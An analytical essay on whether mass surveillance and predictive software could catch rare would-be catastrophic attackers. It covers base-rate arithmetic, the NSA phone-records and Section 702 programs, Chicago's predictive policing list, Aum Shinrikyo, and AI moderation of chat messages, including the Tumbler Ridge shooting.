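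### What a miss costs

A system that catches 99 per cent of 8,300 plotters leaves 83 at large. With "easy nukes", that could mean 83 ruined cities, which civilization might survive. If a single success is enough to end civilization, 99 per cent is almost useless, because the chance of stopping all 8,300 is $0.99^{8300}$, or less than one in $10^{36}$. Even at 99.9 per cent, about eight plotters get through on average, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 4,000.

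For a 90 per cent chance that nobody succeeds, the probability $m$ of missing any given plotter must satisfy

$$(1-m)^{8300}\ge 0.9,$$

so $m$ can be at most about 1 in 79,000. This allowance has to cover every step from the tag to the arrest. If the software missed nobody but officers wrongly dismissed one genuine alarm in a thousand, the system would already be 79 times too unreliable.

The calculation assumes that each plotter's chance of escaping is independent of the others'. If they all follow the same published instructions, the system will tend to catch them all or miss them all, so the risk depends mostly on whether it can recognize the method. A 10 per cent chance that it can't would use up all the risk the calculation allows.

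### Who checks the alarms

The calculation so far assumes one test per person, but a freedom tag tests its wearer all day. If the false positive rate is 0.1 per cent per day, and each day's result is independent, the system will flag 31 per cent of innocent people, or about 2.5 billion, at least once in a year. To limit wrongful arrests to 1 person in 10,000 per year, with tags worn 16 hours a day, the whole system could make only one wrongful arrest in every 58 million hours of wear.

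In *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror*, the security writer Schneier gets an even worse ratio by counting events instead of people. He imagines software that checks a trillion emails, calls, purchases and other events a year in the United States, ten of which belong to real plots. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the software produces a billion false alarms for each plot. The figure follows from his assumptions, but he treats every event separately, whereas a sensible system would combine the evidence about each person before alerting an investigator.

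Reviewing the alarms takes fewer people than one might expect. Suppose the software raises one false alarm per 1,000 hours worn, which is one every two months for each wearer, and an officer needs five minutes to check it. The number of full-time officers, each working 2,000 hours a year, is then

$$\frac{8.3\times10^{9}\times 5840\times\frac{1}{1000}\times\frac{5}{60}}{2000}\approx 2\text{ million},$$

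where 5,840 is the number of hours each person wears the tag in a year. The 29 million officers that half of Bostrom's 140 dollars might buy could handle a false alarm every 70 hours, or about every four days per wearer.

Getting the officers to judge accurately enough is much harder. Two million officers would check about 48 billion alarms a year. If all 8,300 plotters acted in that year and the public tolerated imprisoning a hundred innocent people for each plotter, the officers could wrongly confirm only one false alarm in 58,000. Each officer would check about 24,000 alarms a year, and so could make one such mistake about every two and a half years. The officers would also have to recognize almost every real plotter, but if each plotter set off a single alarm, only about one officer in 240 would see a plotter in any given year. Most officers would probably never see one, which would make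 it difficult for them to stay alert.

Officers would do better to send an inspector than to order an arrest, because a visit is intrusive but much less so than prison. If they sent inspectors to check 1 per cent of the alarms, there would be 1.3 million visits a day, and the average person would get one about every 17 years.

### Repeated looks and shared blind spots

A long preparation gives detectors many chances to catch a plotter. Suppose they check each person 30 times, and each check flags half of plotters and 0.1 per cent of innocent people. If police respond to a single flag, they will miss about one plotter in a billion but disturb 3 per cent of humanity. If they wait for three flags, they will miss one plotter in 2.3 million and disturb one innocent person in 250,000, which is about 33,000 people worldwide, or four per plotter. Mediocre detectors can therefore together meet both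 of the earlier targets easily, provided that their errors are independent.

Repeated checks won't be independent. If one plotter in a thousand works in a place the sensors don't cover, or uses a method the software doesn't recognize, the system will miss that plotter on the thirtieth check as surely as on the first. On average eight would escape, however many checks the system made, and the chance that nobody succeeds would be back to 1 in 4,000. Some false alarms will persist too. If one person in a thousand has an innocent job or hobby that sets off the detector every time, repeated checks will keep flagging the same 8.3 million people. The authorities could investigate them once and then exempt them, but an exemption for people who handle dangerous materials is what a plotter would want. An attack that takes ten minutes may also allow only one check.

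Staged testing uses a cheap test on everyone and a more thorough one on those it flags. Two independent stages, each with 99 per cent sensitivity and a 0.1 per cent false positive rate, would leave only about 8,300 innocent people under suspicion, one for every plotter. But both tests must flag a plotter, so overall sensitivity drops to 98 per cent and 165 plotters escape. A first stage that flagged more people would miss fewer plotters, and the authorities could accept the extra false positives if the consequences of being flagged were mild. In a note, Bostrom mentions barring people under weak suspicion from the equipment and materials they would need, instead of jailing them. Refusing 8.3 million people certain laboratory supplies would be unfair to nearly all of them, but it would do far less harm than imprisoning a tenth as many. This works only if the weapon requires materials that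 can be restricted, so it would not stop one made from glass, metal and batteries.

### The base-rate objection

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, this arithmetic became a common argument against searching the records of whole populations for terrorists. Jeff Jonas, an engineer at IBM, and Jim Harper, of the libertarian Cato Institute, explained it with a medical test in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006). They imagine a country of 300 million where one person in a thousand has a disease, and a test that is 99 per cent accurate. Testing everyone would find 297,000 of the 300,000 patients, but it would also send nearly three million healthy people for a biopsy. A search for terrorists with the same accuracy would flag some three million Americans, and investigating them would take officers away from real leads. Jonas and Harper would rather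 start from known suspects and trace their connections.

One of their examples shows how easily people confuse two error rates. In the days after the attacks, Hank Asher, who owned the data company Seisint, searched its records for traits he thought suspicious, including ethnicity and religion. He produced a list of 1,200 names, five of which belonged to hijackers. Jonas and Harper describe this as a false positive rate above 99 per cent, but that is the share of people on the list who were not hijackers. The false positive rate in Bayes' rule is the share of all innocent people who were put on the list, which was about one in 250,000 of the US population. That is far better than the 1 in 10,000 derived above, yet the list still had 239 wrong names for every right one, because there were only 19 hijackers to find. It also missed 14 of them. As Jonas and Harper stress, Asher already knew who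 the attackers were and how they had operated, so the result is weak evidence of what he could have found beforehand.

Munk (2017), in *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist*, concludes from a review of the literature that such algorithms do not work. The ratio in the title is one possible value. It is roughly the false positive rate divided by the base rate, $f/b$, so it implies a false positive rate of 10 per cent at Bostrom's base rate and 1 per cent at one plotter in ten million. Munk also warns that predictions can reinforce themselves. This could happen if flagged people attracted more scrutiny, the scrutiny produced more suspicious-looking records about them, and the software then learned from those records.

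The US National Research Council, which advises the federal government, reached the same conclusion in 2008. The Noisy Channel (2008), a blog, reported on the Council's study with the claim in its headline that data mining won't find the terrorists, and quoted the study's recommendation of redress for people wrongly harmed. A reader commented that false positives were getting too much attention, and pointed out that if a one-way air ticket looks suspicious, a hijacker can buy a return ticket.

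Kim Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology and security policy, answered Jonas and Harper before the Senate Judiciary Committee in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (Taipale 2007). He accepts their arithmetic. If 3,000 of 300 million people are terrorists, a 99.9 per cent accurate test flags 2,997 of them and 299,997 others. But he calls it naive to imagine that a real system would run one test on one database and punish everyone it flagged. Real systems would use several stages, and a flag at one stage would justify only a more intrusive check at the next. They would also use links between people. Sharing a frequent-flyer number means little, but sharing one with a known terrorist is worth investigating. Once investigators have found one member of a group, they can follow the links to members whom an earlier stage missed.

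Taipale is right that the base-rate calculation does not rule out every possible system, and the examples of staged and repeated testing above support him. His answer to the problem of misses is much weaker in a vulnerable world. He relies on finding missed plotters through their links to others, which works when attackers belong to networks, and he says attacks large enough to threaten national security still generally required organization. A Type-1 technology would remove that requirement, and a lone plotter has no accomplices who could lead the police to him. Taipale also cites studies of model systems that found few false positives and almost no misses, but says real-world systems need more research.

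Chatham House (2019), the British policy institute, points out that most states already try to prevent attacks rather than only react to them, so prediction is central to their work. For ordinary terrorism, the fair comparison is therefore between a machine's errors and those of the officers who would otherwise make the predictions. A system that makes half as many mistakes as they do is an improvement even if most of its flags are wrong. But if one use of a weapon can end civilization, a system that beats current practice may still be far too inaccurate to prevent catastrophe.

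### Learning without examples

All of these calculations assume known error rates. Jonas and Harper argue that nobody could build a good predictor of terrorism, because major attacks are few and differ from one another, whereas companies learn to spot credit card fraud from thousands of cases a year. *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* (Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci, 2020) gives the technical reasons. Learning software needs a reasonable balance of positive and negative examples, and almost all the examples for terrorism are negative. Clues may be scattered across many kinds of record, but each added kind increases both the number of examples the software needs and the risk of chance correlations, such as one between terrorism and shoe size. The software may then do well on its training data and badly on everyone else. Adding names from government watch lists would not solve this, because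 those lists include many innocent people and the software would learn the lists' mistakes.

Data on known terrorists can be extremely scarce. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* reports that one National Security Agency project used data from just seven.

Taipale replies that software can learn to detect the more common activities that precede an attack, such as identity theft, money transfers and weapons purchases, and then combine the results. Experts can also simulate plots, based on what earlier attackers did and what terrorist websites teach. If plotters change their behaviour to avoid detection, the avoidance may itself be visible. When British forces set up a roadblock against the IRA, they often watched the side roads to see who turned off. These are good ideas for known kinds of attack, but they help less with a newly invented weapon, and a person who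 needs only household materials may have no reason to steal an identity or move money.

Testers could also stage plots, but to be 95 per cent confident that the system misses fewer than one plotter in 79,000, they would have to run about 236,000 staged plots without a single miss. Even then, the result would apply only to real plotters who behaved like the actors. False positive rates are much easier to measure, because there are billions of innocent people to try the system on. A government could therefore know quite precisely how many innocent people its system harmed while having little idea how many attackers it would miss. Outsiders might know neither figure; Harper (2007) told the Senate committee that secrecy made it difficult to judge whether the government's programs worked, or even which of them used data mining.

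### How many people would try?

Bostrom's figure of one in a million is a guess based on the variety of human motives. He thinks a first attack would strengthen the case for that figure by making the idea of such attacks familiar everywhere. He compares the motives to those of malicious hackers, some of whom have crippled city services for ransom, but adds that far fewer people would be willing to use nuclear weapons. The number can't be determined from the history of terrorism, because nobody has yet had a cheap weapon that could destroy civilization.

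The figure also includes people who would attack if they could, whereas the base rate is the share of people who are preparing an attack now. If 8,300 people each spent one year preparing, and their attempts were spread evenly over 40 years, only about 200 would be plotting at any time. With a 0.1 per cent false positive rate, the system would flag about 40,000 innocent people for each active plotter.

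The table shows how the requirements change with the number of plotters. Taipale chose his figure only to illustrate the arithmetic. The third row applies the hijackers' share of the 2001 US population to the whole world.

| Share of people plotting | Plotters among 8.3 billion | Innocents flagged per plotter, at a 0.1% false positive rate | Highest miss probability for a 90% chance that nobody succeeds |
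|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (Taipale) | 83,000 | 100 | 1 in 790,000 |
| 1 in a million (Bostrom) | 8,300 | 1,000 | 1 in 79,000 |
| 1 in 16 million (the 2001 hijackers) | about 530 | 16,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in 830 million | 10 | 830,000 | 1 in 95 |

When plotters are rarer, a flagged person is less likely to be one, but the system can miss a larger share of plotters and still be good enough. Critics of surveillance who argue that terrorists are extremely rare therefore strengthen the objection about false alarms and weaken the one about misses. If there were only ten plotters in the world, a system that caught 99 per cent of them would probably be good enough, but it would also flag 8.3 million innocent people.

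### How long would civilization last?

The physician John Sotos approaches the question through time. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, supposes that $E$ people or groups each hold a weapon that can end civilization, and that each has the same independent chance $P$ of using it in any year. The probability that civilization survives $y$ years is $(1-P)^{Ey}$, and the median survival time is about

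$$\frac{0.7}{E\times P}\text{ years}.$$

Sotos puts $E$ at about two today, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. To see how far biotechnology might raise it, he counted the names on scientific papers indexed under "genetic techniques" from 2008 to 2015. He found 1.56 million, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. He accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms, so these figures estimate how many might learn to use a future technique, not how many could attack now. With $E$ at 10,000 and $P$ at one in ten million, civilization would have a 1 per cent chance of ending within about ten years and a median survival of 700 years. If all 180,000 frequent authors had the weapon, the median would fall to 39 years.

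The value of $P$ is also a guess. One in ten million comes from a 2013 model by Cooper, which Sotos generalizes. Cooper gave each person in a population of ten billion that yearly chance of releasing a germ that kills half of humanity on average. Ten billion people with those odds would launch about a thousand attacks in a year, yet the species lasted 8,000 years in the model, presumably because the first attacks leave too few people for many more. Over 50 years of adult life, Cooper's figure means that about one person in 200,000 would attack, which is five times Bostrom's minimum. Neither number is based on observation, so their rough agreement is not evidence for either.

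Sotos doubts that anything short of "pervasive and perfect surveillance" could bring $P$ to zero. But imperfect detection can still greatly lengthen survival. If the system misses a share $m$ of attempts, the median survival time becomes $0.7/(E\times P\times m)$. Catching 99 per cent of attempts multiplies it by a hundred, from 39 years to 3,900, provided the surveillance does not provoke more people to attack. The same 99 per cent was almost useless in the earlier example because all 8,300 determined people try. Here, with 180,000 holders and Sotos's value of $P$, someone makes an attempt only about once in 56 years. Sotos notes that if even one person who has the weapon is certain to use it, the median survival time in his model falls to zero.

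The gain also shrinks if the weapon keeps spreading. Sotos gives a formula for when $E$, the number of people with the weapon, grows at a steady rate. If it grows by 2 per cent a year, median survival is 29 years without detection and about 220 years with it, compared with 3,900 years with detection if $E$ stays constant. To keep the yearly danger constant, the system's miss rate would have to fall by about 2 per cent a year for as long as $E$ kept rising.

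## Have mass data collection and predictive policing caught rare attackers?

Nobody has measured how well any system detects people planning a catastrophe. The closest evidence comes from intelligence programs that collect communications to find terrorists, and from police software that predicts who will be involved in violence or where crimes will happen.

### The NSA's telephone records

From late 2001, the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of most telephone calls in the United States. The program ran on presidential orders until May 2006, when the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved it under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The public learned of it in June 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The fullest account is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties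 Oversight Board, a bipartisan federal agency that had access to classified case files.

The records showed which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept them for five years. Before analysts could search for a number, one of 22 designated officials had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was associated with terrorism. The analysts could then retrieve every number that had been in contact with it, and repeat this step twice with the numbers they found. If each phone had been in contact with 100 others, the three rounds would reach up to a million numbers.

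The NSA collected data on nearly everyone but searched outward from known suspects, the method Jonas and Harper recommended. The program's record therefore tests whether mass collection helps investigators follow links, but it provides little evidence about whether software can pick a terrorist out of a whole population.

After Snowden's leaks, the intelligence agencies listed 54 counterterrorism cases in which either the phone records program, under Section 215, or a separate program, under Section 702, had "contributed to a success story". The news organization ProPublica documented that several members of Congress went further and described all 54 as thwarted plots. Only 12 of the cases involved Section 215. According to The Washington Times (2013), the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, conceded to a Senate committee that the phone records had foiled only one or perhaps two plots.

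The board examined all 12 cases and credited the program with none of them. In five, the records showed only that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts. In the other seven, the records added details, but the FBI had obtained nearly all of them independently. Four of those seven cases were urgent, but the speed of the search did not help stop an attack in any of them. The program arguably identified one unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin of San Diego. He had sent money to the Somali group Al Shabaab, but he was not planning an attack and had been the subject of an earlier FBI investigation.

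Najibullah Zazi's case allows a direct comparison between bulk and targeted collection. In September 2009, the NSA was monitoring an Al Qaeda courier in Pakistan when somebody in the United States emailed the courier, urgently asking for advice about explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Zazi and followed him from Colorado to New York, where he meant to bomb the subway. He gave up after learning he was under surveillance. The only concrete contribution from the bulk phone records was a previously unknown number for an accomplice the FBI had already identified.

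Defenders of the program argued that it could have prevented the attacks of 11 September 2001. In early 2000 the NSA listened to calls between an Al Qaeda safe house in Yemen and a man called Khalid, without knowing that he was in San Diego. He was Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the future hijackers. The board replied that the government knew the Yemeni number and could have asked American phone companies who was calling it. The CIA also knew that Mihdhar had a US visa, but it did not tell the FBI or put him on a watch list. *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, by Cahall, Bergen and Schneider, finds the same failure to use existing information in the case of David Coleman Headley, a Chicago resident who helped plan the 2008 attacks in Mumbai.

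Some officials compared the program to fire insurance, which is worth having even if there has never been a fire. The board replied that there had already been plots to detect. The program gave no advance notice of Zazi's plot, the attempted bombing of an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 or the failed car bomb in Times Square. Three misses are too few to prove a system useless. If misses were independent, a system that warned of 63 per cent of plots would still miss three in a row about one time in 20, but one that warned of 99 per cent would do so only once in a million. The record is therefore compatible with a program that might have helped one day, but not with one that came near the reliability needed in a vulnerable world. Two of the board's five members opposed its call to end the program. Congress ended bulk collection in 2015.

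In a study for New America, a think tank, Cahall and colleagues examined what had started the investigations behind 225 cases since 2001 in which prosecutors charged people linked to Al Qaeda or similar groups. SC Magazine reports that phone records played a notable role in 1.8 per cent of the cases, or about four, and that NSA programs of any kind prompted 7.5 per cent, or about 17. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA snooping didn't make America much safer, report says* reports that informants, community tips and targeted intelligence started most of the rest.

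A reviewer for the legal website Lawfare called the study "fatally flawed". An obvious weakness is that prosecutors may not reveal a secret source in court, and many foreign plots never lead to an American prosecution. The board's conclusion about phone records avoids this problem because the board saw the classified files. The weakness matters more for the study's low figure for NSA programs as a whole, since Section 702 targets foreigners abroad.

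### Targeted collection under Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let the NSA obtain the contents of emails, calls and messages from American communications companies. The agency could target only foreigners it reasonably believed to be abroad. A court approved the general procedures once a year but did not review each target. The government estimates that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), or about one for every 23,000 people outside the United States. Despite this targeting, the program was collecting over 250 million internet communications a year by 2011.

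The oversight board reviewed Section 702 a few months after it reviewed the phone program and judged it far more useful. The Washington Times (2014) reports that the data were "the initial catalyst" for identifying unknown terrorists or uncovering plots in about 30 cases, and supported an existing investigation in about 20 more. These cases led to well over 100 arrests. More than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism drew on the program, according to the summary quoted by Just Security.

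One reason for the difference is that terrorists switched from calls and texts to internet messaging, so phone records lost much of their value while Section 702 became central to tracking plots (Landau and Lubin, 2020). Another is that the contents of a message can show what a person intends, as Zazi's emails did.

Even so, a detection rate can't be calculated from these successes, because arrests don't show how many plots the program missed, and some of those arrested had no plot under way. In its second report, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board cited a Justice Department review which found that 0.4 per cent of targeting decisions had picked out an American or somebody in the United States. That figure counts mistakes about nationality and location. It can't be used as the false positive rate in Bayes' rule, because a target need not be dangerous and could be somebody who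 merely knows something about a terrorist.

Later reviews were also favourable. In 2023, all the board's members agreed that the program "remains highly valuable", and Lawfare notes that 59 per cent of the intelligence in the President's Daily Brief came at least partly from it. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks the program helped stop. A staff report in April 2026 was also positive, but by then the board had only one member because President Trump had pushed out its three Democrats. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) describes the resulting doubts about the findings.

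Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection may continue under a court authorization reportedly granted in March, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). By one calculation, that authorization runs until 17 March 2027. Supporters want to renew the law through the annual defence bill. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, back the effort. Negotiators had not reached a deal by 18 November, and opponents want to require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages. If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Analysts could then no longer monitor many people who are only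 acquainted with a suspect.

### Chicago's list

In March 2013, the Chicago police gave their district commanders a list of 426 people whom software had helped identify as at high risk of involvement in gun violence. The Illinois Institute of Technology built the model, which at first used only two inputs. The first was how many people arrested with the person had later been murdered. The second was how many murder victims had been arrested with someone who had been arrested with the person. The model gave more weight to links from recent years.

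*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) followed the people on the list for a year. Three of the city's 405 homicide victims in that time were on it. People on the list had a 0.7 per cent risk of being murdered, 233 times that of Chicagoans with no criminal record. Even so, more than 99 per cent of them were not murdered, and the list missed more than 99 per cent of the victims.

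A longer list would have included more of the victims, but at a price. The study's figures make it possible to calculate how much.

| People listed | Number | Homicide victims included, of 405 | People listed per victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual list | 426 | 3 (0.7%) | 142 |
| Everyone with a co-arrest link to a murder victim | about 18,000 | 67 (17%) | about 270 |
| Everyone with an arrest record | about 873,000 | 320 (79%) | about 2,700 |

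Even the longest list would have left out a fifth of the victims, because 85 of them had never been arrested.

The list did not reduce violence either. Homicides fell by about four a month when police began using it, but the researchers found similar drops when they tested false starting dates in the preceding months, so the decline had begun earlier. People on the list were no less likely to be shot or murdered than similar people who were not on it, but they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, a figure based on only nine arrests. The police department said this was because officers had used the list to look for suspects after shootings, though its stated purpose was prevention.

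Hardly anyone acted on the predictions, so this was not a fair test of prediction. Commanders received no specific instructions, and nobody mentioned the list in 69 per cent of the management presentations the researchers observed. The Institute improved the model and later reported that 29 per cent of its top 400 people were involved in gun violence within 18 months. Much of the apparent gain over 0.7 per cent comes from counting a more common event over a longer period. Even with the first version, 6.8 per cent of the people on the list were shot or arrested for a shooting within a year. Chicago abandoned the program in 2019.

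### Predicting places

Software has done better at predicting where crimes will happen. In *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, Mohler and colleagues (2015) adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks, on the theory that one burglary raises the risk of another nearby. In Los Angeles, officers patrolled small areas chosen by either the software or a police analyst, with the method assigned at random each day. Across Los Angeles and Kent, England, the software predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did. In Los Angeles, patrols guided by the software reduced crime by an average of 7.4 per cent, while patrols guided by analysts had no significant effect. The random assignment makes this good evidence, although Saunders and colleagues point out that some of the researchers had helped develop the software.

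A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no such benefit (Hunt and colleagues, 2014, *Evaluation of the Shreveport predictive policing experiment*). It randomly assigned police districts to use either a predictive model or ordinary maps of crime hot spots, and property crime fell no further with the model. The researchers thought the program might not work, the trial might have been too small to detect an effect, or some districts might not have carried it out properly. The result doesn't rule out a modest benefit like the one in Los Angeles.

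In 2023, journalists at The Markup checked predictions by Geolitica, the company that grew out of the Los Angeles research, against crime reports in Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 of 23,631 predictions from 2018 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below half a per cent. This is consistent with the Los Angeles result, because burglary is so unlikely in any one small area during any one shift that software could choose areas much better than chance and still be wrong nearly every time. But an officer learns little from a single prediction, even for a common crime.

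### Feedback loops

Police records depend on where officers look as well as where people break the law. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but the police have recorded 60 offences in the first and 40 in the second. Software sends one extra patrol each day to the district with more recorded crime, and each patrol finds one offence, which appears to confirm the software's choice. After 100 days, the first district has 160 recorded offences and the second still has 40. The first district's share of recorded crime has risen from 60 to 80 per cent without any change in actual crime.

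*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) analysed this process mathematically and proposed giving less weight to offences that officers find because the software sent them. The problem is smaller for burglary and car theft, which victims usually report, than for drug offences, which police mostly find by looking for them. In Los Angeles, Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler (2018) found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when software directed patrols and days when analysts did. But both methods relied on police data, so the comparison cannot show that either was unbiased.

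Predictions about individuals can also create a feedback loop. People on Chicago's list were 39 per cent more likely than similar people to have a recorded interaction with the police. Being arrested with someone else creates the kind of link the model counted, even without a conviction. *Patrolling the Future* (2020), an undergraduate thesis, found that people eligible for the list were 2.07 times as likely as comparable people to be found not guilty of all charges. People with earlier drug arrests accounted for most of the difference. One possible reason is that police were arresting eligible people on weaker evidence.

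Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* (2025) reports that almost three-quarters of police forces in Britain have used some form of predictive software. Amnesty argues that the records this software uses carry past discrimination into future policing.

A system searching for catastrophic attackers would be more exposed to such feedback loops than one searching for burglars. Burglary victims report crimes in places the software didn't flag, which partly corrects the data. A secret plot has no victim to report it until the attack, so a group that nobody watches would continue to look harmless.

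### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult led by Shoko Asahara, is the best-known private group to have attempted mass killing with both biological and chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands.

The police missed the cult's first attacks, which were biological. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig et al., 2011) reconstructs the cult's weapons work, partly from interviews with imprisoned members. From 1990 the cult tried to produce botulinum toxin, and in 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, and local officials investigated but did not find the cause. The cult's own mistakes prevented any deaths, since its toxin did not work and its anthrax was a harmless strain used in vaccines.

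The police had much more evidence about the cult's sarin. The cult killed eight people with it in Matsumoto in June 1994, though investigators at first suspected a local man whose wife was among the injured. By November, they had found traces of sarin by-products in soil near the cult's compound, and a newspaper reported the discovery on 1 January 1995. The cult then hurriedly destroyed most of its stock. The police planned a large raid for 22 March, but Asahara expected it and ordered the subway attack for 20 March, using a small, impure batch.

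In the months before the subway attack, the main failure was that the police did not act on the evidence they had. They had held physical evidence for about four months and had long-standing suspicions about the 1989 disappearance of a lawyer who had opposed the cult. But responsibility was divided among regional forces, and officials were wary of moving against a registered religion. More surveillance would have added to evidence they were already slow to use. In the case of the anthrax attack, the authorities failed to detect what the cult was doing. Cameras alone might not have helped, since officials who visited the building did not understand what was happening there. Microphones probably would have, because several members had to discuss the plan, though a person working alone would not need to.

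### From ordinary crime to catastrophe

The failure to act on available information is directly relevant to catastrophic attacks. Agencies failed this way with Mihdhar and Aum, and Chicago's commanders did so less dramatically. Better detection software does not make an agency share a name or determine when it should raid a compound.

The success in Los Angeles does not carry over to catastrophic attacks. The software there could learn from thousands of burglaries, which tend to recur in the same places, and its developers could check its forecasts within days. Chicago had hundreds of homicides a year and arrest records for some 873,000 people, and its first list still missed nearly every victim. Software meant to predict catastrophic attacks would have almost no examples to learn from. A 7.4 per cent reduction is welcome for ordinary crime, but it would be little use against people able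 to end civilization.

These results don't prove that a much more intrusive system would fail. The phone program recorded who called whom, and Chicago's first model counted links between arrests, so neither provided much evidence of anyone's intentions. Bostrom's freedom tags would provide far more. Zazi gave himself away in an email, and a system that scanned everyone's messages could in principle have flagged it without prior information about the courier, if it could distinguish his questions from the innocent ones people ask about chemicals every day.

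## Can AI that reads messages and watches video recognise a planned attack?

AI can now read far more messages than any police force could, and it picks out people who write openly about killing, but it is much worse at telling which of them mean it. In the best-documented failure, before a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026, the software flagged the future attacker, but the people who reviewed the alert decided not to call the police.

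### From message to alarm

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company monitors ChatGPT using hash matching, classifiers and reasoning models. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files, so it cannot detect new ones. A classifier learns from labelled examples to score any message, including new ones, for features such as violent threats. Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. They can apply a written policy to a whole conversation, which helps because a message may look harmless until it is read alongside twenty others. Software usually has to turn speech into text before a model can assess it.

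The operators choose a threshold, and conversations that score above it go to trained reviewers. A reviewer reads the surrounding messages, looks at the user's earlier behaviour, and dismisses the case, bans the account or passes the case on for a fuller investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It uses human reviewers because software may detect worrying signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance".

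### Errors in reading text

Few researchers have measured how well software recognises a planned attack in ordinary messages. *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025), which tested open language models on threats of self-harm and harm to others, found only a handful of earlier studies. Better error figures exist for related tasks.

*SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety service on bullying, scams and similar harms in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. The service wrongly flagged 1.3 per cent of the harmless English cases and 4.3 per cent of the harmless cases originally written in Ukrainian. In the three categories where it made false alarms, only 18 to 36 per cent of its flags would be correct if one message in a hundred were harmful. Some harmless cases differed from harmful ones by only a few words, so the service might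 do better on everyday messages. But messages that reveal a plan for mass murder are far rarer than one in a hundred, which would lower the share of correct flags.

In three other categories the service raised no false alarms, but each category had fewer than 120 harmless English cases, so these results are compatible with a false positive rate of 3.2 per cent.

A system can also have a good overall score and still be useless. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) simulated a company in which a few employees were a threat to their employer, and asked language models to find them. DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both had an F1 score of 0.80, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases found. But that score measured only their final verdicts. At the earlier stage of choosing whom to investigate, DeepSeek wrongly picked out 2.1 per cent of innocent employees and Llama 81.3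 per cent. DeepSeek sent three people for review in total, and Llama sent 41. A third model, Llama 4 Maverick, kept its false alarms down partly by ignoring ambiguous clues, some of which pointed to real threats.

Today's leading models are stronger than these and probably make fewer mistakes. But some errors occur because the text leaves out information the model needs. *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs* (2025) points out that language models have trouble with offline context and with the social nuances of talk about conflict, and that people often disagree about which posts are violent. "I'm going to kill him" might be a joke between brothers or a plan, and even a model that reads English perfectly can't tell which without knowing more about the people involved.

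### Errors in watching video

Video systems work in much the same way. Software takes frames from the recording and passes them either to a detector for listed objects, such as guns, or to a general model with a written instruction. Researchers often test such software on UCF-Crime, a collection of 1,900 surveillance videos covering 13 kinds of event, including fights, arson and shootings. Half of the videos contain one of these events, whereas a real camera may run for years without recording any. The crimes in the videos are already in progress, so a good score is evidence that software can recognise a shooting, which is much easier than recognising that somebody is preparing one.

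France let police and transport operators test video-analysis software at large events around the 2024 Olympics. Official evaluators found it fairly good at detecting people in forbidden areas but poor at detecting abandoned bags and fires. All three tasks are simpler than judging what a person intends to do with a bag.

In October 2025, a gun detector at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a student's bag of crisps for a weapon. The school district's security staff checked the alert and correctly cancelled it. But the principal did not notice the cancellation and reported the alert, and armed police handcuffed the student.

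### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Over several days in June 2025, she had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account for human review. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* reports that about a dozen employees discussed the messages and some urged senior managers to contact the police. The managers declined. The company banned the account for breaking its rules on violence, but did not think it showed a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", which was its standard for contacting the police.

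OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting, the force confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). After the police published the attacker's name, the company discovered that she had used a second account. Its existing software for catching banned users who return had missed her, which was a failure of detection, unlike the decision in June.

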